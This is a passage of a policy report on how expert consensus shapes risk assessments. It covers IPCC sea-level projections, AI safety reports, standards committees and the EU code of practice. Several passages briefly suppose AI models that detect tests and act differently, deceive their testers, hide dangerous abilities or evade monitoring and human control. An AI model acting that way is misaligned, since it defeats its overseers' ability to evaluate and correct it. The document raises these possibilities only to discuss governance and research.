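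Oppenheimer and colleagues were mainly concerned about structural uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether a model includes the right processes. A group can easily agree on a range if every member uses similar models, but the range will be too narrow if all the models lack the same process. They give the ozone layer as a precedent in the long excerpts published by Grist, an environmental magazine. From 1974, scientists projected ozone loss from reactions between gases. Most researchers discounted reactions on the surfaces of particles, and assessments generally played down the doubts of researchers who disagreed. In 1985 scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole, which the surface reactions turned out to explain.

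Structural errors can lead an assessment to overstate the cost of a safeguard as well as to understate a danger. Oppenheimer and colleagues also criticised estimates of the cost of cutting emissions, because most of the models left out the possibility that climate policy itself would speed up technical progress.

Solomon and other IPCC authors rejected the criticism in a letter to *Science* in January 2008. Its opening lines, reproduced in India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), accuse Oppenheimer and his co-authors of "several misleading statements", including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. According to a summary by Skeptical Science, a website about climate research, Solomon and colleagues pointed out that the IPCC report openly stated that there was no consensus on how large the effect of fast ice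 loss might be.

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008) replied in *Response* that a number in a prominent table gets far more attention than a qualification in the text. People often cited the 59 cm maximum without any qualification. When Peck (2007) asked in *Climate Scientist Questions Consensus Process* whether much information had gone unreported, Oppenheimer mentioned Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish critic of climate policy who was then using the published range to argue that sea-level rise was no great problem.

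Both sides were partly right. The IPCC disclosed the omission, so nobody can fairly accuse it of hiding the risk. But the IPCC knew that policymakers would use the table, and it left the least understood part of the danger out of the table's total.

Later interviews cast doubt on the idea that pressure to agree caused this. *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry, 2012) reproduces the conclusions of a study in which O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer interviewed people involved in the sea-level assessment. None of them mentioned pressure to reach a consensus, and they agreed that the new observations were the main cause. O'Reilly and her co-authors thought that the way the IPCC had organised its writing teams made the uncertainty seem greater. Oppenheimer had also helped write the original criticism, so the study reported evidence against his own earlier explanation.

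The IPCC's procedures also didn't force the authors to leave the number out. Another team in the same assessment had published the full spread of estimates of climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, even though experts disagreed widely about it. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction*, published in 2013, list four choices open to the sea-level authors:

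- They could use the ice-sheet models and explain their faults.
- They could present several simpler estimates side by side. They considered this, but the research was new and journals had not yet reviewed it.
- They could describe their total as a probable lower bound.
- They could assume that ice would keep flowing at its recent rate, and explain in the text what this left out. They chose this.

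Describing the range as a probable lower bound would have taken little effort and no new research. The description would have been slightly inaccurate, because the flow might also have slowed, but the possible reduction was only 2 cm, and the possible increase was at least several times larger.

The omission fits this report's definition of a dropped risk because the authors had figures for faster ice flow and moved them out of the main total. There is no sign that anyone wanted them removed because sea walls are expensive or because a collapsing ice sheet was too frightening. The authors required a method they could all defend, and they couldn't find one for the ice, so they didn't add a number for it. Many readers then treated the missing number as zero.

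### A preference for undramatic findings

Brysse and her co-authors suggest another cause, "erring on the side of least drama", in which scientists demand stronger evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones because their colleagues value restraint and distrust dramatic claims. This habit would make scientists underestimate dangers more often than they exaggerate them, whereas ordinary caution would produce errors in both directions.

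To test this, Brysse and colleagues reviewed comparisons of IPCC projections with later measurements. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year on average, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 mm a year. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank faster than any of the IPCC's models had simulated. None of the projections included greenhouse gases from thawing permafrost, which holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

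The interviews supported the same explanation. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the ozone hole, said scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios had been worse than those in the IPCC report. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC assessments, thought both had underemphasized the more extreme possibilities.

Scientists also had reason to fear overstating a risk more than understating it. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. Their chemistry was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused them of causing a panic, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough.

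However, the evidence that this bias is general is fairly weak. The studies that Brysse and colleagues reviewed used overlapping data, and some covered periods too short to separate a trend from natural fluctuations. The IPCC had estimated that natural variability might account for about 1 mm of the annual sea-level rise between 1993 and 2003, which would explain much of the gap between projection and measurement. The IPCC's first report overestimated warming, and its statements on hurricanes were slightly stronger than those of a separate expert group. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, the Harvard researcher Alexis Berg also disputes the broader claim that climate scientists badly underestimated the problem, because their projections have been largely consistent since at least the 1980s.

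It is also unclear how much of the bias comes from consensus, since a scientist who dislikes drama will be cautious even when writing alone. Brysse and colleagues suspect that the tendency is stronger in groups, and note that individual scientists published estimates of up to 2 metres soon after the IPCC's report. But those scientists had newer research to work from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the group.

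### How the upper end came back

The IPCC's next report, in 2013, gave a "likely" range for sea-level rise and repeated a caveat that the collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could add several tenths of a metre. Kopp and colleagues, most of whom had worked on IPCC assessments, examined five regional assessments that had used these projections without the help of an IPCC author. In the report, "likely" meant a probability of about 66%, but four of the five assessments treated the range as having a 90% probability, and none used the intended meaning. Four made some attempt to allow for extra Antarctic ice loss, but only one did so because of the caveat.

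The IPCC's 2021 report therefore put the uncertain processes in its main tables and graphs. It used several ways of modelling the ice sheets, each of which gave its own probability distribution for the rise in sea level. Suppose that one model gives a 17% chance of a rise above 0.9 metres, and another gives a 17% chance of a rise above 1.6 metres. Averaging the two requires agreement on how much to trust each model. The report instead used a "probability box", which encloses all the distributions and is wide when the models disagree. In this example, the box would put the level that has a 17% chance of being exceeded somewhere between 0.9 and 1.6 metres.

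They made separate boxes for processes in which they had medium confidence and for a wider set in which they had low confidence. The second box drew on a survey of experts' judgments and included marine ice cliff instability, the proposed collapse of tall cliffs at the edge of an ice sheet, one after another. Under very high emissions, the 95th percentile for sea-level rise by 2100 was 1.6 metres with the medium-confidence processes and 2.4 metres when the low-confidence ones were included.

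The 2021 Summary for Policymakers showed the high-end case as a dashed line on its sea-level graph and stated that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets. Uncertainty is "deep" when experts don't know, or can't agree on, which model is right or what the probabilities are. The governments and scientists who approved this text could disagree about whether ice cliffs would collapse, as long as they agreed that the possibility was serious enough to show and that nobody could give it a reliable probability. This is the kind of meta-consensus that Dryzek and Niemeyer described.

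This is strong evidence that an assessment can reach consensus without leaving out the upper end of a risk. The same organisation restored a contested, high-stakes outcome after changing how it presented disagreement, while still seeking consensus and approving its summary line by line. But this took 14 years, and the label on the dashed line could still mislead people. The IPCC called it a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline" and defined "low-likelihood" to include outcomes whose probability is not well known. Someone who reads only the label will probably assume that experts have judged the outcome improbable.

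### When the high end turns out too high

Publishing uncertain worst cases can also do harm. *Sea-level projections, adaptation planning, and actionable science* (Lipscomb, Behar and Morrison, 2025) traces what happened after a 2016 study in *Nature* found that ice cliff collapse could make Antarctica alone add more than a metre to sea level by 2100. A US government report then adopted an extreme scenario of 2.5 metres. California's official high-end planning figure rose from 1.4 metres in 2013 to 3.1 metres in 2018, then fell to 2.0 metres in 2024.

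Later research had undermined the original result. In 2021 the researchers behind the 2016 study and others reduced the projected Antarctic contribution to half a metre or less. Lipscomb and colleagues see an emerging consensus that scientists can rule out, with at least medium confidence, a rise of more than about 1.5 metres by 2100. As a worst case, the 59 cm at the top of the 2007 range was much too low, and the highest estimate used for planning, 3 metres, was much too high.

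Lipscomb and colleagues recommend basing spending only on findings that a diverse group of experts holds with medium or high confidence. Planners could still use low-confidence findings to prepare for contingencies. In one of their examples, a town builds a levee for a rise of 1 metre, leaves room to reinforce it for 1.5 metres, and then hears of a new study suggesting 3 metres. The town should change its contingency plan if doing so costs little, but probably not if it would have to buy a wide strip of extra land now.

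This is sensible advice for a slow-moving danger that people can measure every year. It is less suitable for loss of control of AI, which might happen quickly and be impossible to reverse. By the time researchers had medium confidence that a system could escape oversight, it might already have done so. An AI regulator that followed the same rule would need contingency plans that could take effect before the strong evidence arrived.

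IPCC scientists have also objected when others exaggerated the high end. *UN sea-level report misinterprets already-stark IPCC assessment* (Kopp, Drijfhout and colleagues, 2024) criticises a technical brief by the UN secretariat, which claimed that a growing number of studies pointed to a larger and faster rise than the IPCC had assessed. The paper argues that the brief misread the IPCC's 2021 report and gave an unbalanced account of newer research, without the safeguards of the IPCC's own review process. Oppenheimer, who had argued seventeen years earlier that consensus hid the extremes, co-wrote this defence of a consensus process.

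### Why experts hide disagreement

The scientists who assessed sea-level rise in 2007 said openly that they had no consensus. Other groups present a united view that their members don't hold. *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), by the philosopher John Beatty, examines one such group, scientists who had to decide the maximum acceptable dose of radiation. Concerns about their credibility and authority influenced their choice between reaching a consensus and reporting accurately how much they disagreed.

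Beatty distinguishes what each expert believes from what the group "jointly accepts", the position its members agree to present as theirs. A scientist might privately think that a limit is twice as high as it should be and still accept it in public as the group's position. The scientist hasn't necessarily said anything false, but outsiders are likely to mistake the joint position for a shared belief.

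In passages quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Masking Expert Disagreement*, Beatty considers why experts would hide their disagreements. They may think, paternalistically, that a single message is better for the public, as some parents think it better not to argue about discipline in front of their children. They may also worry that open disagreement might make people doubt whether they know enough to give advice. That risk is greater for experts who have no record of good advice to point to when they disagree.

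This second reason applies especially to new fields. Weather forecasters can show how often they were right, but nobody has a record of predicting whether advanced AI will escape human control. If Beatty is right, panels on AI will be more tempted to hide disagreement than panels in older fields, even though their readers have a greater need to know about it.

Masking can weaken or strengthen a warning. If 25 members of a panel of 40 think a risk is serious and 15 don't, the panel might agree on a mild sentence that hides how worried the majority is, or on a stark one that hides the doubts of the other 15. The IPCC debate was mostly about weakened warnings.

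Hulme also gives the case for a common position. Many people expect scientists who follow the same rules of reasoning to reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, so open disagreement may look like bias or carelessness. But he cites an experiment in which similarly qualified experts reached quite different conclusions from identical data. Opponents of climate policy have exploited the expectation of agreement by pointing to any dissenter as proof that the science has failed. Experts who claim unanimity encourage this tactic, because a single exception then seems to refute them. Oppenheimer told Peck that he fully expected sceptics to exploit open debate within the IPCC, but thought climate science was by then mature enough to withstand this.

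### Loss of control in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* has a similar purpose to an IPCC assessment, but it is chair-led, so its writers can keep a sentence that some experts reject.

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, stated that experts broadly agreed that existing AI systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. Experts disagreed about the next several years. Some thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it only modestly likely but worth attention because the harm could be so severe.

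The 2026 edition again judged that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities. It added that models were improving at relevant tasks, such as working without supervision, and that they could more often tell a test from real use. It also said more about why experts disagree.

Neither edition dropped the risk, and both included people who think it serious and people who think it far-fetched. This is better than the IPCC's 2007 treatment of ice sheets in one respect, because the disagreement is part of the main account of the risk. But "some experts" could mean 3% of a field or 60%. The 2023 survey of AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk shows much more clearly how opinion is distributed. Anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention would need this information as well as a list of positions.

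Bengio et al. call the problem facing governments an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on thin evidence may impose useless or harmful measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be too late. Planners made both mistakes in the sea-level case. Those who relied on 59 cm planned too little protection, and California's planners in 2018 planned too much.

### The narrower scope of the 2026 edition

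The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped the previous edition's sections on the concentration of the AI market in a few companies, the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries, bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. It kept cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, unreliable systems, loss of control and effects on jobs, and added a section on risks to human autonomy, such as people relying too heavily on AI.

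The report kept loss of control but dropped subjects that are far less speculative. Bias and copyright disputes are already occurring, and few researchers doubt that AI data centres use a lot of electricity. If drafting groups tended to remove severe and contested risks, they would have removed loss of control and kept the others. The report's purpose explains its scope better than any pressure for agreement does, since Bengio's team wanted to complement the UN panel by leaving it the broader range of subjects.

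The narrower scope might still have made the report easier for AI companies to accept. Paying for copyrighted training data would be expensive, while a discussion of future loss of control costs nothing until a government acts on it. But there is no evidence that companies asked for the change. Either way, readers should not take the missing subjects as a judgment that those harms are unimportant, especially if they have not read the UN panel's report.

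### The United States withholds its support

The United States supported the 2025 edition but declined to back the one published in February 2026. Bengio told *Time* that the US government had commented on earlier drafts and then chose not to sign the final version. It is unclear whether the government objected to something in the text or was avoiding international commitments in general. It had completed its withdrawals from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization weeks earlier.

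The US refusal to endorse the report didn't stop its publication, and the discussion of loss of control stayed in. If every government had needed to sign, the other countries might have weakened the text to keep US support, as the G7 countries may have done in 2025. Because Bengio's team controlled the wording, the US could withhold its endorsement but not veto a sentence. However, the US, which has many of the leading AI companies, can now more easily treat the report as someone else's opinion.

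This case doesn't show that chair-led reports are immune to pressure, because writers who want a government's support may soften a draft before that government complains. Only the drafts and the US comments would show whether that happened here.

### Broad consensus at the United Nations

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report in July 2026. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by a vote. The panel has a mandate to document disagreement as well as agreement, but it presented the report as one of "broad consensus", meaning that no member has to agree with every point.

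These two aims conflict unless the panel shows where its members differ. A statement that scientists poorly understand the risk of AI-assisted biological attack, for instance, describes the evidence but doesn't indicate whether two members or twenty think that others exaggerate the danger. The IPCC's 2021 report dealt with a similar problem by giving separate projections for processes with different levels of confidence. An AI panel could do something comparable, even without numbers, by stating which conclusions nearly all its members accept and which depend on an assumption that many of them reject.

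The panel's members warned of catastrophic outcomes and named loss of control as a risk, even though some members come from rival countries. Under a unanimity rule, a few sceptics could have blocked those warnings.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues criticised the report from the other direction, arguing that it smooths over disagreement and favours frontier risks over other harms. If they are right, the panel's search for agreement concealed doubts about severe risks rather than leaving those risks out of the report. The debate about the IPCC mostly overlooked this form of masking, which would lead governments to see the danger as more certain than it is.

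The complaint that consensus smooths over disagreement is easier to support, because readers of a text adopted by broad consensus can't tell a sentence that 39 members believe from one that 25 believe and the others tolerate.

Whether the panel favours frontier risks depends on what a fair balance would be. Ranking harms by how many people they already affect would give far more space to discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs, while ranking them by how bad they could become would give more to loss of control and biological attack. Both rankings are defensible, and a panel can't choose between them on scientific evidence alone, so it should explain which one it used. This choice matters more for the *International AI Safety Report* because its scope is narrower.

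### Why research agendas are easier to agree on

The Singapore Consensus shows that people agree more easily when they only have to decide what to study. The first edition came out of a conference in Singapore in April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, including researchers from rival American AI companies and from Chinese universities. They grouped their research priorities under assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. The 2026 edition kept the focus on research.

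Both editions say the agreement is partly due to how little competitors lose by sharing such research. A better method for detecting whether a model is deceiving its testers is useful to both OpenAI and Alibaba, and neither loses customers if the other has it too.

Research can also win support from people who disagree about the danger. A scientist who expects models to learn to evade monitoring and one who doesn't can both support an experiment to test this, because each expects the result to prove the other wrong. The result might also change one scientist's mind, which a compromise on wording can't do.

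Some safety research would help competitors or attackers. To test thoroughly whether a model can assist with a biological weapon, researchers need dangerous knowledge that governments don't want to share. Companies may also be reluctant to reveal how they train their models, even if outside researchers need those details to find faults. Contributors can agree that such research is a priority long before anyone gives researchers the access they need to do it.

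An agreed research agenda also doesn't settle what to do before the results arrive. In 2007, scientists assessing sea-level rise could all have agreed that ice flow needed closer study. Coastal planners still had to decide how high to build, and the most prominent figure they had was 59 cm.

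## Standards committees and the EU code of practice

Committee members have more reason to fight over each sentence of a technical standard than of a research agenda, because a standard sets out what companies must do now. Many AI standards come from a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, counts 44 published standards from this subcommittee and 48 in development.

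### From proposal to published standard

Suppose a national body proposes a standard on testing AI agents and wants it to include the sentence "The developer shall test whether the model behaves differently when it can detect a test." The sentence has to get through several stages.

| Stage | What happens | What the draft needs to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body or committee outlines the new standard | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and four or five members willing to send experts |
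| Working draft | Experts write the text in a working group | Agreement in the working group |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment, and the group answers each comment | Consensus or, in case of doubt, two-thirds of the participating members that vote |
| Enquiry draft | National bodies vote and comment again | Two-thirds of participating members' votes, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
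| Final draft | National bodies vote on the finished text | The same as for the enquiry draft |
| Publication | ISO and IEC issue the standard | Nothing further |

A committee can skip the vote on the final draft if the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes. Abstentions don't count. If 30 participating members vote on an enquiry draft and nobody else does, it passes with seven votes against and fails with eight, so one country can't block a standard by voting against it.

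Most of the bargaining happens before the vote, under a looser definition of consensus. Standards bodies share this definition, which requires only that no important interest sustains its opposition. ISO and IEC add that "consensus need not imply unanimity". If someone keeps objecting, the committee's leaders decide whether the objector represents an important interest. If so, they have to try in good faith to resolve the objection, but they don't have to succeed. A large industry association will easily qualify as an important interest, while a lone researcher worried about models that behave well only during tests might not.

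The sentence about testing is most at risk when the working group reviews comments. A country whose main AI company finds the test expensive might ask the group to replace "shall" with "should". In ISO and IEC documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a company could then skip the test and still claim to meet the standard. Moving the sentence to an "informative" annex would have the same effect. The editor can make either change quickly, and it may win a vote. Members then vote on the whole document, so those who wanted the stronger sentence can defend it only by voting against everything else in the standard.

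The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has no formal membership and doesn't decide by counting votes, although people at a meeting may hum to show which option they favour. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282; Resnick, 2014) explains that a working group has rough consensus once it has addressed every issue, even if it has not accommodated every objector. Five people who point out a real flaw therefore prevent rough consensus if a hundred others ignore it, but a hundred opponents of a design might not if the group has properly answered their only technical objection.

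Under this rule, a company that disliked the testing requirement would have to explain what was wrong with it, not just refuse to agree. But the rule works best when engineers can settle an argument by building something and testing it. If one member says that future models will learn to hide dangerous abilities and another says they won't, nobody can test those models yet. The chair then has to decide whether the group has answered the objection or is just tired of discussing it.

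### How waiting decides disputes

A committee that can't outvote a determined opponent often has to wait for one side to give up. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2012) describes this as a war of attrition. Two companies each want their own proposal to become the standard, but would accept the other's rather than have no standard. They can't combine the two designs, and neither can pay the other to withdraw, so each holds out, hoping the other will concede.

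A simple version, in which everybody knows what is at stake, shows how expensive this can be. Let S be the amount by which the winner does better than the loser, c what a month's delay costs each company, and h the chance that a company concedes in a given month. A company is indifferent between waiting and conceding when another month's cost equals the expected gain from waiting, so

$$c = hS \quad\text{and}\quad \text{expected delay} = \frac{1}{2h} = \frac{S}{2c}$$

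The factor of 2 is there because either company may concede. If the winner gains €60 million more than the loser and each month costs each company €2 million, the dispute lasts 15 months on average. Each company therefore loses an average of €30 million by waiting, which equals the value of an even chance of winning. Both would have done better to toss a coin on the first day, which would have given them the same chance without the cost of waiting. If the stakes double, the average delay doubles too.

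A coin flip, however, picks the worse proposal half the time. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, each company privately knows how good its own proposal is, and the one with the better proposal holds out longer. Waiting therefore helps the committee choose well, but sometimes the delay outweighs that benefit and an immediate random choice is better. Farrell and Simcoe also find that a neutral party can improve on both waiting and random choice by breaking a deadlock, even if that party can't tell which proposal is better. Reducing the winner's advantage helps too, for example by making companies license their patents cheaply.

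The assumption that delay hurts everybody often fails for safety requirements. A company that would have to run a costly test saves money every month that the standard is late, so it has no reason to concede, even if its arguments are weak. People who want the test have to choose between a weaker standard now and a stronger one at some unknown date. Delay therefore favors the party that is happiest without a standard. Outsiders may see only a long series of reasonable-sounding comments and never an open refusal.

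In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2012) tested whether commercial interests slow down standard setting, using IETF records from 1993 to 2003, when the internet changed from a mainly academic network into a large business. The median time from first draft to final specification rose from about seven months to about fifteen. Technology was also getting more complicated, which could have slowed the work by itself, so Simcoe compared proposed standards with documents that the IETF publishes but does not make into standards, so companies have less to gain by controlling them. He used participants' email addresses to measure how commercial each working group was. Proposed standards slowed down more where commercial participation was higher, and the other documents didn't show the same pattern.

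This is good evidence that commercial stakes slow a consensus process even when its rules stay the same. The problem is probably worse for AI safety, because most companies at the IETF wanted some standard so that their products would work together, whereas a safety standard mainly protects people other than the companies adopting it.

### Europe's late AI standards

Standards are normally voluntary, but the EU's AI Act gives some of them legal force. If a company follows a "harmonised" standard, regulators must presume that its system meets the matching requirements of the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the authorities then have to prove that it doesn't. The first harmonised standards cover high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure.

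In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European bodies made up of national standards organisations, to deliver the standards by April 2025. Their joint committee on AI missed that deadline. The two bodies told Euronews in 2025 that the work would extend into 2026, partly to "ensure consensus from the European stakeholders", as Kroet reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*. The Commission renewed its request in June 2025. The new deadline was August 2026, according to the committee's slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025).

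The slides attribute the slow progress to the technical complexity of the work, the time needed to reach consensus, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard. The Commission attributed most of the delay to a shortage of technical expertise, according to the December 2025 issue of the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. Consensus was one cause among several, and nobody has measured how much of the delay it explains. It did create a lot of work, though, as members filed more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions on the risk management draft alone.

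At a meeting on 14–16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* sets out two measures:

- A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive them "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry.
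- If national members approved a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a formal vote. The committee would deal with the remaining comments in the next version.

The leaders of several of the standards projects wrote to ask for the consensus process to be restored. According to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), they objected that having handpicked experts finish the drafts broke the bodies' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. The law firm CMS reported in *Speed vs Safety* (2025) that some drafters also thought the change would seriously harm standardisation. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that the enquiry was still open to everyone. According to ETUC's November newsletter, the committee's chair then prepared a plan to apply the decision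 that took account of the experts' concerns.

The small drafting group resembles Farrell and Simcoe's neutral party because it can end a deadlock that the full committee can't. Whether it is neutral depends on who chooses its members, and the project leaders' complaint about handpicked experts was fair. But the national members still had a vote and soon used it.

On 14 October, as the boards began their meeting, a working group of the committee unanimously approved a draft on quality management, the internal procedures a company uses to keep its AI systems within the law. The national members then rejected the draft at the enquiry stage. To pass, a European ballot needs the support of at least 55% of the members that vote, representing at least 65% of the population of the voting countries. The draft failed on both counts and attracted 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence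 standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The unanimous vote of the experts in the working group had given little indication of what their national organisations would accept.

The faster route to publication could not be used for this standard, because it applies only after a successful enquiry. The committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March 2026 to review requested changes, and a formal vote followed in June. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard, EN 18286, on 12 July. It took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

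The October 2025 measures were supposed to deliver the other main standards by the end of 2026. But on 21 October 2026, EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard in place, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date. The committee had submitted its draft risk management standard for enquiry in May, and the German consultation on it, listed in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), ran until 11 November. The measures may have saved time, but they fell far short of the target.

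In May 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready. Rules for uses such as hiring and policing moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028. People rejected by a faulty hiring system will therefore wait 16 months longer for protections that legislators had already agreed on. There is no evidence that anyone stalled the committee to achieve this, but companies that wanted to avoid the rules benefited from the delay as much as if they had caused it.

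The Commission has since proposed changes that would cut the average time for developing a European standard from six years to four. They include clearer deadlines and clearer rules for "common specifications", a fallback for when standards are late, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). A company has less reason to hold up a committee if it expects delay to lead to the Commission's own rules rather than to no rules.

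The hurry also affected what went into the standards. Some members had contributed material for a catalogue of AI risks, but the working group set it aside to finish the risk management standard sooner, planning to return to it in 2026. By July 2026, the Luxembourg data sheet listed a checklist for AI risk management among the committee's projects, probably the successor to that catalogue. The checklist will be a technical report, which informs readers but contains no requirements. The main draft also gives examples of hazards in an informative annex. Members had proposed a fuller list, which the group moved out of the binding text, so it counts as dropped, although the stated reason was speed, not a dispute about the risks.

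Outsiders can't easily check whether the same happened to particular risks, because the committee's projects are confidential. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, asked the European Commission for one working group's minutes and for the affiliations of the committee's experts. The Commission replied that it held neither, as it later explained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Seven Commission officials observe the committee's work but don't write the standards. The Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. Researchers won't have the best evidence about what these committees remove until the standards bodies publish their drafts and comments.

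### A process without a limit

A company can meet the existing standards for AI management without keeping its risks below any particular level. ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard, requires an organisation to set its own criteria for AI risks, assess its systems against them, treat the risks it finds and keep improving its procedures. The Commission decided that the standard's goals and definitions didn't match the AI Act and asked for EN 18286 instead. However, EN 18286 is also about how a company organises its work.

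CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the European draft where a limit on risk would be most likely to appear, deliberately omits one. According to its scope clause, providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". One maker of hiring software might allow its system to wrongly reject one qualified applicant in a thousand, while another might allow one in fifty, and both could follow the process. The second company would have to justify its figure, since the draft requires providers to take into account the generally acknowledged state of the art, and an auditor might not be convinced. But the auditor couldn't point to a number in the standard that the company had exceeded.

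The need for consensus may not explain the missing limit. The AI Act itself requires only that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable", and the legislators who wrote it could decide by majority. The draft also covers everything from exam marking to power grids, so no single number would make sense. Consensus could still have contributed, because a company that accepts one error in fifty and one that accepts one in a thousand can both vote for a requirement to have criteria.

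Standards committees can agree on numbers when they have something to measure. IEC 61508, a standard for the safety of electronic control systems, defines four levels of reliability. The strictest requires a system in continuous use to average less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, which engineers can estimate from the failure rates of components. Users still have to analyse the hazards of their own machine first to work out which level it needs. Nobody has comparably good failure rates for an AI agent that might evade its monitors, so any number a committee set would probably be arbitrary.

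A required process still has some value, because a company that has to write down its criteria before it tests a system will find it harder to relax them quietly when the results are bad. But a certificate that a company has followed the process doesn't show that its system is safe, and the buyers and regulators who rely on the certificate may assume it does.

### How the code of practice chose its risks

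The European standards concern high-risk systems, not the general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for those models. It relies instead on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps developers show they comply with the AI Act. Following the code does not give developers the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

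The Commission appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to lead the drafting of the code, and more than 1,000 participants commented on their drafts, including AI companies, academics and civil society groups. The participants never voted on the text, and none had a veto. The chairs started in the autumn of 2024, published three drafts and finished on 10 July 2025, about two months late. This took less than ten months, compared with more than three years between the Commission's first request for standards and the adoption of EN 18286. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the standards process, because the code covers a handful of companies and standards have to suit thousands.

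Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The code lists some that every signatory of its safety chapter must address, and the list changed between drafts.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
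| Large-scale manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| AI that automates AI research | Mandatory | A capability that may contribute to other risks | A capability that may contribute to other risks |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Mandatory | Optional | Not listed, but companies must look for risks to fundamental rights |

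The second draft, of December 2024, still required companies to assess the risk of discrimination. The final code is slightly stricter about discrimination than the third draft was. Signatories have to look for further systemic risks in several broad categories, including fundamental rights. Each company decides whether discrimination by its model is serious enough to qualify, but must always treat loss of control as a systemic risk.

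This is the reverse of what the EU's expert group did in 2019, when it kept non-discrimination among its main requirements and reduced the long-term risks to a vague paragraph with a footnote. Like the narrower scope of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, this outcome counts against the idea that drafting groups tend to remove contested, high-stakes risks.

The drafters based the change on the AI Act's definition of systemic risk as specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Even a simple program for sorting job applications can discriminate, and other parts of the Act already cover such programs. But only the most advanced models are likely to be able to escape human control or help an amateur build a biological weapon.

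Rights groups had a good reply, since the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, and the Act's introductory text names harmful bias as well as problems of control among the systemic risks to consider. A general-purpose model can also spread discrimination more widely than a single hiring program, because thousands of companies may build products on it. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had helped to negotiate the Act protested that the third draft made the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. Reporters Without Borders, which wanted the code to protect access to reliable information, left the process, but its departure didn't restore anything to the mandatory list. In 2019, by contrast, industry's threat to walk out had been enough to remove the words "non-negotiable".

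Developers of openly released models had different objections to the list. Hugging Face, which hosts such models, argued that the drafts gave too much weight to speculative dangers compared with harms people could already observe, and that small developers would struggle to meet requirements designed around the largest companies. Their difficulty is partly technical. A company that offers its model only through its own website can watch how people use it and withdraw it if something goes wrong, but a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can do neither. Loss of control stayed on the list even though these developers disputed the risk and would find the safeguards burdensome.

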